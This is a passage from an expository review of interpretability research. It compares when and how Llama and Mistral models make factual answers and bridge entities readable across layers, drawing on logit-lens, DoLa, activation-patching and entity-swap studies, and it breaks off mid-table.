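TruthfulQA's correct answers are often whole sentences, so their first token may not name anything. If the answer to a question about swallowing watermelon seeds begins "The seeds pass through", the study tracks "The". In Gao's illustration with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the top ten tokens at an early layer include "The" and "It". An answer that starts with either word could therefore count as readable before the model has retrieved any fact.

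This could also explain a difference between types of question. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model from Alibaba, answers to questions about logical falsehoods had a mean first layer of 22.1, while answers about history, psychology and weather were all late. Gao concludes that models compute some answers earlier than they recall memorised ones, and reports the same ordering in Llama and Mistral but gives no figures for them. The two families are similar in this respect, but answers to logic questions may simply tend to start with common words such as "Yes" or "No".

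Tokenisation may also help explain why facts become readable earlier in Mistral. Llama 3.1's vocabulary is four times as large, so a cutoff of 10 in Mistral covers the same share of the vocabulary as a cutoff of 40 in Llama. Gao varied the cutoff only for Qwen, where raising it from 10 to 20 lowered the late share by 5.7 points and raising it to 50 lowered the share by 13.2 points. A similar drop in Llama would close less than a third of its gap with Mistral.

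Mistral's smaller vocabulary also splits more words into pieces, which can reach the top ten more easily than whole words. If a tokenizer splits "Sacramento" after "Sac", that fragment can enter the top ten because the model assigns a high probability to another word that starts the same way. This can't happen when "Sacramento" is a single token. However, vocabulary size can't explain the results for all five families in the study. Pythia 6.9B has about 50,000 tokens, far fewer than Llama, yet it had the highest late share, at 93.4%.

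The handling of spaces could matter more. Mistral's tokenizer normally puts a space in front of any text it encodes, while Llama 3's does not. If a researcher encodes "Paris" on its own, Llama 3's tokenizer returns the form without a space, which the model would rarely predict mid-sentence. The lens would then miss "Paris" in Llama even when the form with a space ranked first. This is only a possibility, because Gao doesn't state which form the study used, but it would raise Llama's late share without any difference in the facts the models store.

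### Does the attention window explain it?

Gao attributes Mistral's earlier readings to sliding-window attention. The late share was highest in the two models with standard attention and lower in Qwen and Llama, which use grouped-query attention. It was lowest in Mistral, the only model with a sliding window.

Even with a list of possible answers, a TruthfulQA prompt would be far shorter than Mistral's 4,096-token attention window, so the window cannot have changed how the model processed the prompt. The window could still have influenced the weights during training, but studying one model is not enough to separate that effect from the effects of Mistral's training data or tokenizer. Gao acknowledges that the link is observational and that the study did not test it by changing the attention mechanism.

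Training alone can produce a gap this large. In a pilot test, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had a late share of 37.3%, compared with 85.9% for the base model. The two have the same attention and layers, yet they differ by 49 points, more than Llama and Mistral do.

A controlled test would compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the window. Comparing versions of Mistral 7B would be easier, since version 0.2 dropped the window, but any other changes to the training would make the result harder to interpret.

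### The tuned-lens check

To test whether late readings are an artefact of the logit lens, Gao trained a tuned lens on 2,000 samples of Wikipedia text and applied it to all 817 questions. The late share was 85.7%, almost the same as the logit lens's 85.9%. But Gao ran this check only on Qwen2.5-7B, so it gives no direct evidence about the gap between Llama and Mistral.

The match is also weaker than the totals suggest. Only 74.9% of questions had the same first layer under both lenses. Even if all of those were late answers, 11.0% of questions must have been late only under the logit lens and 10.8% late only under the tuned lens, so at least a fifth switched category when the lens changed. Cohen's kappa for the two lenses' labels can be no higher than about 0.1, which is barely above chance.

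The two lenses also give different first layers for the answers that don't appear late. The mean first layer fell from 27.3 with the logit lens to 25.1 with the tuned lens, although the late share barely changed. Excluding late answers, as before, the mean is about layer 23 with the logit lens and about layer 8 with the tuned lens. This difference may partly reflect the tuned lens's tendency to anticipate the model's final output. Because results for individual questions differ so much between the lenses, we can't use this check to determine how much of Llama's late share comes from the lens.

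Gao's other check has the same limitation. Removing the final normalisation from Qwen did not change the first layer at which any fact became readable, and Gao takes this as evidence that late readings come from the residual stream itself. But if Gao removed only the division by the vector's size, the ranks could not have changed anyway.

The study also set the output of each attention head to zero at the layer where the answer appeared, and measured how far the answer's rank fell. In both Llama and Mistral, the effect was spread almost evenly across the heads. The most influential tenth of the heads accounted for 9.8% of the total in Llama and 9.9% in Mistral, compared with the 9.4% expected if all heads mattered equally. The other three families gave almost the same result, so it isn't evidence that Llama and Mistral are especially similar.

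### How both models list several answers

A first-appearance measure records when a word enters the top ten but not what happens to it afterwards. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, followed answers through the layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They asked each model for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, so it had to recall several correct answers without repeating any. The table shows how often all three answers were right, averaged over three wordings of each request.

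| Request | Number of subjects | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 72.8% | 70.2% |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 14.1% | 9.1% |

They analysed only the correct lists, which avoids one of the main problems with the TruthfulQA comparison. They also applied the logit lens to what attention and the MLP each add at a layer, rather than to the whole hidden state, at the last token of the prompt. A component's score for a word is positive if it pushes towards that word and negative if it pushes away. They normalised every component by dividing it by the size of the final hidden state, so contributions from different layers are on the same scale.

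When the models list several answers, they first promote all of them and then suppress the ones already given. Suppose a model has listed Paris and must now name a second French city. In the middle layers, attention mainly raises the score of "France", which suggests that it is copying information about the country to the last token. From the middle layers onwards, the MLPs raise the scores of all three cities, including Paris. From about layer 28, both attention and the MLPs lower the score of "Paris".

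The attention output at a layer mixes information from every earlier token, so it cannot show which one caused the suppression. To separate them, Yan and Jia developed Token Lens. For a chosen set of tokens T, such as those that spell "Paris", they compute each head's contribution,

c(head) = Σ p(t) v(t), summed over the tokens t in T.

Here p(t) is the attention weight from the last token to t, and v(t) is the value vector, which holds the information the head copies from t. The contributions of all heads are joined, multiplied by the layer's output matrix, and decoded into word scores.

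In an invented example with one head, the decoded contribution from "France" is +0.3 for "Paris" and +0.6 for "Lyon", and the contribution from an earlier "Paris" token is −1.0 for "Paris" and 0 for "Lyon". The total attention output therefore scores "Paris" at −0.7 and "Lyon" at +0.6. Token Lens shows that the suppression of "Paris" comes from the earlier "Paris" token, while "France" still promotes it slightly.

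Attention to the subject raised the subject's score in the middle layers and slightly raised the answers' scores at about layer 25, most clearly for cities. Attention to previous answers lowered their scores in the final layers. Attention from the last token to itself then raised the scores of all three answers from layer 28 onward, with the next answer scoring highest.

MLPs have no direct access to earlier tokens, so Yan and Jia blocked attention from the last token to chosen tokens at every layer and measured how the MLPs' scores changed. Blocking the subject reduced the MLPs' support for the answers. Blocking previous answers made the MLPs suppress those answers less, but also promote new answers less, so earlier answers help the models recall further ones. In a separate test, Yan and Jia added noise to the subject or to previous answers, then restored individual activations from a normal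 run. Restoring the most important activations raised the probability of the right answer by about 0.55.

Yan and Jia report the same mechanism in both models, including when they asked for five films instead of three. This is direct evidence that Llama and Mistral process answers in a similar order, but weaker evidence that they do so at the same depth, because the main results average the two models. If one began suppressing old answers at layer 27 and the other at layer 29, the average could still show the change near layer 28. The two models also received differently worded prompts.

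Mistral's version 0.2 doesn't use sliding-window attention, so the shared pattern doesn't depend on it. The study also shows that a readable word doesn't reliably predict what the model will do next. At the second answer, the MLPs still promote "Paris" strongly, although both models have learned not to repeat it.

### The same route for right and wrong answers

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, compared Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B version 0.3 without decoding words from intermediate layers. They gave both models 12,293 prompts about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured the change in the output probabilities with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

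JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), where m = (p + q)/2.

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that the tuned lens also uses, and JS is zero when the two distributions are identical. The researchers classed an error as associated with the person if blocking the name changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated otherwise. An example of an associated error is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears with his name.

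| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Detecting associated errors | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Detecting unassociated errors | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The last two rows come from classifiers trained on the last token's final hidden state. The score is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. In both models, the hidden state was much more useful for recognising answers that had little to do with the person than for separating true associations from false ones.

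Cheang and colleagues corrupted the hidden states of the name or the last token at each layer, and blocked attention between them across five layers at a time, to find where each mattered. For both correct answers and associated errors, the name mattered most in early layers, attention between the name and the last token in middle layers, and the last token in upper layers. This matches an earlier account of factual recall by Mor Geva and colleagues (2023), in which the model first builds up information about the subject, then moves it to the last token, and finally extracts the answer. Unassociated errors depended much less on any of these steps.

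The attention result is partly circular, since the researchers used attention to define the categories. Corrupting the hidden states gives more independent evidence, and the researchers report similar patterns in Mistral. In Llama, the last-token hidden states for different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 in early layers. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to 0.5 for unassociated errors. The representations became specific to each person mainly when the model used information about that person.

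Both models received the same prompts, so this comparison is better matched than the one on lists. But similar totals don't show that the models were right about the same people. If their knowledge were unrelated, they would both answer about 957 of the same prompts correctly, and the maximum possible overlap is 3,354. The study also doesn't show whether an answer becomes readable at the same layer in each model, because it measures where the output is sensitive to changes, not which words the hidden states represent.

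### DoLa and the timing of true and false answers

The depth at which answers appear has practical consequences for decoding by contrasting layers, or DoLa, which aims to make a model's answers more factual. It starts from the idea that correct answers gain probability in later layers, while common falsehoods are already likely earlier on. At each step, DoLa picks the candidate layer P whose logit-lens distribution differs most from the final one, L, by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It then scores each word as

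score(w) = log(p_L(w) / p_P(w))

and turns the scores back into probabilities. Words with too low a probability at the final layer are excluded.

Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4 as the capital of Australia, and an earlier layer gave them 0.25 and 0.05. The probabilities grew by factors of 2 and 8. If these are the only two words considered, DoLa turns those factors into probabilities of 0.2 for "Sydney" and 0.8 for "Canberra". But if both words had a probability of 0.01 at the earlier layer, the factors would be 50 and 40, and "Sydney" would still be more likely.

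Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found that most models are closer to the second case. They tested DoLa on ten models using TruthfulQA and FACTOR, in which a model chooses the true continuation of a news passage. Each figure below is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | TruthfulQA, normal | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, normal | FACTOR, DoLa |
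|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26% | 32% | 58% | 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 29% | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |

DoLa helped the first Llama family, on which its developers had tested it, but made no difference to Llama 3 8B or Mistral. These results come from the best settings found for each model, which should favour DoLa if anything.

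Da Silva and colleagues plotted logit-lens probabilities for TruthfulQA answers in Llama 3 8B and Mistral. In each model, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers stayed low and then began to rise at the same layer, so earlier layers provide little information about which answer is true. In this respect, the two models resemble each other more than Llama 3 resembles the first Llama in its response to DoLa. The plots are consistent with Gao's finding that many Mistral answers enter the top ten before the final layer, because a word can rank tenth with a probability far below 1%.

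Models still differed in how their predictions developed. Da Silva and colleagues measured how little each attention or MLP output h changes the residual vector r, using a quantity they call apathy:

apathy = (1 + cos(r, h)) × (|r| − |h|).

Apathy is high when a component's output is small and points the same way as the residual stream vector it is added to. In some models, apathy stayed low through more layers, meaning that components kept changing the residual stream. Apathy seemed to start rising at the same layer where the top word gained probability.

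Two design features, attention type and vocabulary size, were examined as possible causes, but neither predicted where the steering methods failed. In OLMo, an open model with published training checkpoints, the late rise was present after 100 billion of about 2.7 trillion training tokens. This suggests that it develops early in training, at least in that model.

Part of DoLa's original success came from a scoring error. Its developers added up scores without converting them to probabilities, and because the scores were positive, longer answers received higher totals. Da Silva and colleagues reproduced the effect without using any earlier layer. They made all of a model's normal scores positive and added 20 to each, which raised TruthfulQA accuracy from 31.6% to 36.2% in Mistral and from 32.0% to 34.3% in Llama 3 8B.

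Gao found that DoLa raised accuracy from 20.4% to 22.8% in Mistral, but only from 19.0% to 19.3% in Llama. Differences in prompts and scoring could explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. Da Silva and colleagues put six worked examples before each question.

Gao argues that the late share predicts whether DoLa will work better than a method that adds a "truthful" direction to the hidden states, and describes DoLa's advantage as rising steadily with the late share. But DoLa did 20.9 percentage points worse than the other method in Mistral, 31.6 points worse in Llama and 9.9 points better in Qwen. DoLa's advantage falls before it rises as the late share increases, so these three results don't support using the late share as a general measure of how a model processes facts. The other method improved Llama and Mistral by almost the same proportion, about a third, despite their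 very different late shares.

### Why late answers are compatible with early bridge entities

In Llama 3 8B, Biran and colleagues could decode the bridge entity at the entity position from about layer 9 on average. That is roughly 20 layers before the mean layer Gao reported for answers in Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are compatible because they concern different words at different positions. The model can represent Texas at "Dallas" in an early layer, but it can't output Austin until attention has carried the information to the end of the prompt. The stages that Cheang and colleagues found in both models would produce this order.

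Some of the gap also comes from the decoding method. Biran and colleagues decoded answers at the end of the prompt from layer 13.5 on average, far earlier than Gao did. They used Patchscopes, which lets the model process a hidden state further, so it can put information into words even if the unembedding matrix can't yet decode it. Their prompts were short factual completions that the model answered correctly, whereas TruthfulQA consists of questions designed to cause mistakes.

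Llama and Mistral may therefore show answers at different layers even if they represent bridge entities at the same layer. For example, both could represent Texas at layer 9 but show "Austin" several layers apart. They could also represent Texas at different layers and show "Austin" at the same layer.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were equally accurate on Yu and colleagues' two-hop prompts. If Mistral recalled facts about three layers earlier than Llama, it would have more layers left for the second step and might answer more of these prompts correctly. The equal accuracy therefore doesn't support earlier recall in Mistral, but it doesn't rule it out, because accuracy depends on much besides timing.

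## Do the models use the entities that the lens reads?

The clearest evidence that a model uses an unstated entity is still Anthropic's 2025 experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California changed its answer to Sacramento. Researchers have since made similar edits in Gemma and, for other concepts, in Llama. Nobody appears to have published one for Mistral. The best causal evidence that covers both Llama and Mistral comes from translating common nouns, which is a different task from recalling a fact about a city or a company.

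### Replacing Texas in Claude

A neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so there is usually no "Texas neuron" to edit. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate Claude's MLPs with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled each feature by reading texts that activate it.

The researchers graphed how the features affect one another and found a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. The graph describes the imitation network, so they then changed the features in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and Claude answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Claude answer with something that was not a capital. Claude seems to represent the place and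 the request separately and then combine them.

The California features used in the swap came from the same prompt about Oakland. Some of the other replacements had to be applied more strongly, and in those the new entity was not an American state.

The swap shows that Texas can determine the answer in one model on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues present this example as a selected success, and report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the swap doesn't show how much the normal answer depends on Texas.

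### The same edit in Gemma

The swap that Zahedi and colleagues made in Gemma needs only the directions that a lens associates with words. Their main results all come from Gemma-3-4B-it, so they are not direct evidence about Llama or Mistral.

The logit lens's direction for a word w is its row in the unembedding matrix, u(w). With J(ℓ) as the average Jacobian, and ignoring normalisation, the Jacobian lens's score for w is

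u(w) · J(ℓ)h = (J(ℓ)ᵀu(w)) · h,

so its direction for w at layer ℓ is J(ℓ)ᵀu(w). Let d(old) and d(new) be the directions for the old and new words, each scaled to length 1. The swap is

h′ = h − (h · d(old)) d(old) + s |h · d(old)| d(new).

The middle term removes the part of the hidden state that points towards the old word. The last term adds s times as much towards the new word, and the absolute value keeps the addition from pointing away from the new word.

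In an invented example, d(Texas) is (1, 0, 0), d(California) is (0, 1, 0), the hidden state is (2, 0, 5) and s is 4. The result is (0, 8, 5). The third coordinate, which could hold anything else the model has computed about Dallas, stays the same.

The researchers wrote 46 two-hop prompts about American cities and 51 about cities elsewhere, and kept those that Gemma answered correctly. Most of its wrong answers either gave the intermediate answer, such as "Florida" for Tampa, or repeated the city. Llama 2 7B also often gave the intermediate answer on Yu and colleagues' prompts about relatives.

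| | State prompts | Country prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 25 of 46 | 30 of 51 |
| State or country readable at the city, Jacobian lens | from layer 7 | from layer 15 |
| State or country readable at the city, logit lens | from layer 22 | from layer 24 |
| Swap at the city gives the new capital | 92% | 98% |
| Same swap with logit-lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| Swapping the city's own name instead | 65% | 85% |
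| Swap at the answer position gives the new capital | at most 8% | at most 22% |

The layers are medians, and a word is "readable" if it is among the lens's top five. Neither lens ever put a wrong state, taken from another prompt, in its top five at the city.

The swap at the city worked about as often as copying the whole hidden state from a prompt about another city, and random changes never worked. The success rates come from the best layer for each set, which was layer 21 for states and layer 18 for countries. The 92% rate for states is based on 40 pairs and has a 95% interval of 82% to 100%.

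Swapping Texas for California worked better than swapping Dallas for Oakland. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that later tokens use the state from this position more than the city. That is the natural interpretation, although the lens may also have a better direction for a famous state than for a city.

The logit lens would have been misleading here, because it shows the state 15 layers later than the Jacobian lens does and its directions redirected barely a third of the answers. Researchers who tested Llama and Mistral with logit-lens directions alone could miss most of the prompts where the state affects the answer.

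### A readable state with little effect

"Texas" is also readable at the answer position. Across the state prompts, the Jacobian lens showed the state there from a median of layer 23 and the capital from layer 27, and the state appeared first in 92% of cases. This looks as if the model first identifies the state and then uses it to find the capital.

The edits don't support the claim that the models use the entities that the lens reads. When the researchers swapped the state at the answer position, the models almost never answered with the new state's capital. On the Dallas prompt, Gemma answered "California" instead of "Sacramento".

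Copying whole hidden states shows when the information moves to the last token. Copying the city's hidden state from the Oakland prompt changed the answer up to layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25 on. Copying the last token's hidden state changed the answer only from layer 25 on, so by then the last token holds the information needed to answer. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that Gemma works out the capital from the state at the city position, not from the copy at the last token.

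However, the edit may behave differently at the end of the prompt. The average cosine between a word's Jacobian-lens and logit-lens directions is only 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 20, but it rises to 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33. Adding "California" at the last token in a late layer therefore partly pushes the model towards outputting "California" directly. A model that did use the state there could still give that answer if the push was strong enough. The failed swap is good evidence that the state has little influence at the answer position, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

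The country prompts are harder to interpret. In 77% of them, the capital became readable at the answer position in the same layer as the country or an earlier one, as it would if the models had memorised a link from city to capital. But swapping the country at the city position changed the answer in 98% of pairs.

These results can both be true. Gemma might work out the capital at the city position, so that the country and capital reach the end of the prompt together. Or it might answer from a memorised link by default but use the country when the edit makes the country much stronger, as these swaps did by adding four times as much of the new word as they removed of the old one. A successful swap shows that a model can use the country to find the capital, but not that it found the original answer this way.

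Zahedi and colleagues could also read some answers before Gemma had written any reasoning. They looked at multi-hop questions that Gemma answered correctly when told to think step by step. The final answer ranked first somewhere in the question for 39% of these under the logit lens and 43% under the Jacobian lens, while a plausible wrong answer ranked first for at most 5%. But they made no edits in this experiment, so it is unknown whether the early answer influences the written one.

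### Where the edit fails in Gemma

The same swap worked less often on prompts that require a single fact. Each prompt gave five worked examples and then a word, such as "France", for which the model should answer "Paris". The researchers swapped the word's direction for another word's, using s = 2, and checked whether the model gave the other word's answer.

| Task | Swap, Jacobian lens | Copying the whole hidden state |
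|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 95% |
| Word to antonym | 0% | 80% |
| English word to French | 1% | 88% |

The rates in the table are for the best layer. At the layers where the fact swaps worked best, logit-lens directions succeeded for only 2% of country pairs and 16% of product pairs. On a separate set of 20 pairs, the Jacobian swap worked 79% as often as a copy at the same layer for countries, and 62% as often for products.

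The small size of the swap explains part of the shortfall. It changed the hidden state by only 1% to 5% of its length, and when it failed, the model usually kept its original answer. The two-hop swaps were twice as strong, so their higher success rates don't mean that Gemma relies more on a state that isn't named in the prompt than on a country that is.

The antonym and translation results show a different problem. Copying the hidden state changed most answers, so the word was there, but the Jacobian lens could not read it. The lens averages over many contexts and keeps the effects of a word that are consistent across them. Words with more dictionary senses ranked lower at their own position in layer 4, and Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the lens cannot read such words until the context has picked out one meaning.

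A lens direction may be less reliable for a company than for a state, because "Apple" and "Amazon" have other common meanings, while "Texas" nearly always means the state. If the success rate in Llama or Mistral is lower for companies than for states, the ambiguous names could be the reason.

In a small pilot on Gemma-3-1B, Zahedi and colleagues found that swaps between countries succeeded in 90% of cases with the Jacobian lens and 23% with the logit lens. Their software also runs Llama and Mistral models and can fit a new lens for them, so the two-hop test would be easy to repeat. Both families would need the same edit strength s, because a stronger edit in one would make its entities look more influential.

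### English words inside Llama and Mistral

The most direct match between the two families on an unstated word comes from translation. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 four translated word pairs and asked it to complete a fifth. In a typical prompt, the model had to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. The English word "flower" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the logit lens often ranked it first in the middle layers.

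The experiments used 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens in both Chinese and English. Other tests used German, French and Russian. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, the word probabilities were nearly uniform up to layer 40. English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese dominated in the last ten layers. The 7B and 13B models showed the same order.

The researchers repeated the analysis on Mistral 7B and report results consistent with those for Llama 2. They show the Mistral results as plots and call them initial evidence, so we can't say whether "flower" appears at the same layer in both models or on the same prompts.

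It would be easy to conclude that both models translate into English and then into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues are more careful. They measured how closely a hidden state points towards the output words in general, with a quantity they call token energy:

E(h)² = average of cos²(h, u(w)) / average of cos²(u(v), u(w)).

The top average covers all words w, and the bottom one covers all pairs of words v and w. In the 70B model, E stayed at about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%. While the lens was showing "flower", most of the hidden state pointed in directions that have little effect on any word's score. The researchers suggest that the middle layers represent the concept of a flower, and that this concept lies closer to the English word because most of the training text was English. "Flower" would then be a side effect of how the lens reads the concept rather than a separate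 step.

### Patching concepts in both families

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the idea of a shared concept by editing the models' hidden states. They started with Llama 2 7B and 200 pairs of translation prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asked the model to translate "book" from German to Italian, and the second asked it to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. For each pair, they copied the last token's hidden state from the first prompt into the second, at one layer at a time.

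| Layer of the copied state | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, the original answer |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Copying at layers 12 to 16 changed the language of the output but not the concept. The model had apparently computed the output language by those layers but had not yet moved the concept to the end of the prompt.

This could still happen if the model had a separate representation of "book" for each language, so the main experiment used averages. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the last token of the word to be translated, using prompts in several languages. They then inserted the average at the position of "lemon" in a chosen layer and every layer above it. The model should be able to use the average if the languages share a representation, but the average should be a confusing mixture if each language has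 its own.

Llama 2 7B translated the averaged concept into Chinese, and did so better than with the states from a single prompt. The replacement worked when it began at layer 15 or below but had no effect from layer 16, presumably because information about "lemon" had already reached the last token. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages did not help, so the benefit came from combining languages. Dumas and colleagues suggest that some languages lead the model to the right concept more reliably than others, and that averaging strengthens what the languages have in common.

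The researchers repeated both experiments on other models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B version 0.3. In both of these models, averaging across languages again raised the probability of the correct translation, and averaging across prompts in one pair of languages did not. In the single-state experiment, the stage where the model gave the original word in the wrong language was less pronounced in Llama 3 and Mistral than in Llama 2 7B. The researchers take this as a hint that the two newer models work out the language and the concept closer to the same time. In this respect, Llama 3 resembles Mistral more than it resembles Llama 2.

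This is stronger evidence than a matching lens reading, because the inserted concept changed what both models wrote. But the per-model results are again plots, and each vector was inserted into the model it came from. The experiment shows that each model has a concept of a book that works across languages, but not that the two concepts relate to other concepts in the same way.

Translating nouns also differs from recalling facts about entities. A translation prompt names the concept in French or German, and the model needs only one more step to translate it. The Dallas prompt doesn't mention Texas, so the model has to retrieve it and then use it to look up another fact. Common nouns are also familiar to any large model, so two models could both translate "book" correctly but differ on which company made a little-known video game.

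Names would also suit the method poorly. "Texas" is spelled the same in English, German and Italian, so an average over those languages could work just because the inputs were nearly identical. Dumas and colleagues avoided this problem by tracking only words whose first tokens differ between languages, a rule that would exclude many place names and most company names.

In Gemma, the same type of edit redirected 73% of country prompts but only 1% of English-to-French ones, although copying the whole hidden state worked well for both. Whether an edit succeeds depends on the kind of word, so Mistral's results on nouns may not carry over to states and companies.

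### Moving an entity from one question to another

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, ran a related test with named entities on Llama, but not on Mistral. They asked whether the change caused by replacing an entity in one question has the same effect in another. If a model has a general representation of a product, it should be able to use that representation to answer questions about both the product's developer and its programming language.

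One example replaces SLIB, a piece of software, with JDeveloper, whose developer is Oracle Corporation and whose programming language is Java. The researchers record how the replacement changes the hidden states halfway through the model in questions about the programming language. They add that change to a question about SLIB's developer and let the remaining layers run. They then compare the result with what happens when the question really does name JDeveloper, using the contrast

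c = log P(Oracle Corporation) − log P(Java).

In an invented example, if the real replacement raises c by 4 and the transferred change raises it by 3, the error is 1. Predicting no change would give an error of 4, so the transfer removes 75% of the error. In the study's first set of entities, the transfer removed 49% of the error in a 1B Llama model and 46% in an 8B one.

The transferred change was less effective at making the model give the specific answer to each question. Sometimes it made "Oracle Corporation" more likely whether the question asked about the developer or the language. To isolate the useful part of the effect, Chen and colleagues measured how far the change moved the model towards the answer to the question asked. In the 1B Llama model, the error on this part was 11.4% larger with the transfer than with a prediction of no change. The 7B and 8B models from Qwen and Llama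 passed the study's tests for this part on a new set of entities. So the changes in the middle of a Llama model carry information about the entity that the model can use for other questions, but a small model may not use it to answer the right question.

The study also shows that a detail of the input format can look like a difference between model families. Llama's and Gemma's tokenizers normally add a marker at the start of a text, but the original tests left it out. In Gemma-2-2B, the transfer removed only 22% of the error without the marker and 58% to 68% with it. A comparison of Llama and Mistral should give both models their usual start marker, because otherwise a gap in the results could come from the input format.

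### More than one route to a fact

An edit can fail even when the model normally uses the entity, because the model may have another way to reach the answer. Back-patching showed that a hidden state can become useful when different layers process it. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked systematically for alternative routes to the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 facts that each model could recall.

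For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which Merkel's name needs no more processing. They froze the hidden states at her name after a given layer, so that all higher layers received the same vectors, and checked whether the model still answered "German".

They then looked for layers the model could skip when processing Merkel's name. They ran the same prompt about Bill Gates, which leads to "English", and sent Merkel's hidden states through only a few layers. The skipped layers received Gates's hidden states instead. If the answer was still "German", the model had not needed the skipped layers to process Merkel's name. At each step, they took the longest jump that preserved the answer. In their illustration, the search goes from the input to layer 4 and then to layer 8.

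To find an alternative, they repeated the search without requiring it to finish by the layer found in the first step.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average final layer, main path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average path length, main path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average final layer, alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |
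| Average path length, alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Both models could recall most facts through at least two paths, or sets of layers, and the alternative path usually used deeper layers. For about a third of the prompts, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other still gave the right answer. The search tried only a small share of the possible combinations of layers, so there are probably more paths than it found.

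In Llama, freezing the hidden state at Merkel's name at layer 5 shows that later layers don't have to change it. "German" may not be stored there yet, because layers at the end of the prompt can still process what they read from that state. The depth of the alternative paths also depended on the method. Their average final layer in Llama rose from 13.9 to 17.7 when the skipped layers received a frozen copy of Merkel's own state instead of Gates's.

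A model doesn't always need a readable name to recall a fact either. Hochman and colleagues applied Patchscopes to multi-token names and recovered the full name along only 12.9% of the main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. The model still recalled the fact in every case. So a model may be using an entity even when we fail to decode it.

It is unknown whether models use the alternative paths in ordinary runs, and Hochman and colleagues note that these paths could be leftovers from training. The paths could still matter when a researcher edits a hidden state. If the researcher removes "Texas" from one layer at the Dallas position, the rest of the hidden state still represents Dallas, so a later layer could retrieve Texas again. Hochman and colleagues cite earlier work that found this kind of self-repair in other parts of language models. Overwriting everything at the position leaves much less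 information from which the model could recover Texas. When the researchers let the main path finish and then replaced the name's hidden states in all later layers, over 99% of answers changed in both models.

A failed swap at one layer therefore doesn't show that a model ignores the bridge entity. Making the same edit at several layers at once, as Dumas and colleagues did, makes recovery less likely. It also reduces the risk of choosing a layer that suits Llama but comes too late in Mistral.

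Parallel routes can also make two models look more different than they are. Suppose that in both models the route through Texas adds 3 to the score of "Austin", and that a direct link from Dallas adds another 2 in Llama and 4 in Mistral. A perfect swap from Texas to California removes 3 from "Austin" and adds 3 to "Sacramento", which starts at 0. Llama's top answer then changes to "Sacramento", by 3 to 2, while Mistral's remains "Austin", by 4 to 3, even though the route through Texas contributes the same amount in both models.

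| Invented scores | Austin before | Austin after | Sacramento after | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5 | 2 | 3 | Sacramento |
| Mistral | 7 | 4 | 3 | Austin |

The swap moved the difference between the two scores by 6 points in both models, and only the strength of the direct link differs. To see this, we would need to record the scores as well as the answers, because counting only changed answers would lead us to conclude that Llama uses the state and Mistral does not.

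## Do Llama and Mistral arrange entities in the same way?

When a text names an entity, Llama and Mistral seem to place it among other entities in similar ways. The most direct evidence is a 2025 study in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B resembled one another more than any of them resembled GPT-2. The study covers only entities that appear in the text, so it doesn't show where either model places an unstated entity, such as Texas in the Dallas prompt.

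### Measuring an arrangement

Two models' hidden states can look unrelated and still give the same reading, so researchers compare arrangements using only the relations among items within each model. Suppose three invented models represent Texas, Oklahoma and Bavaria as follows.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
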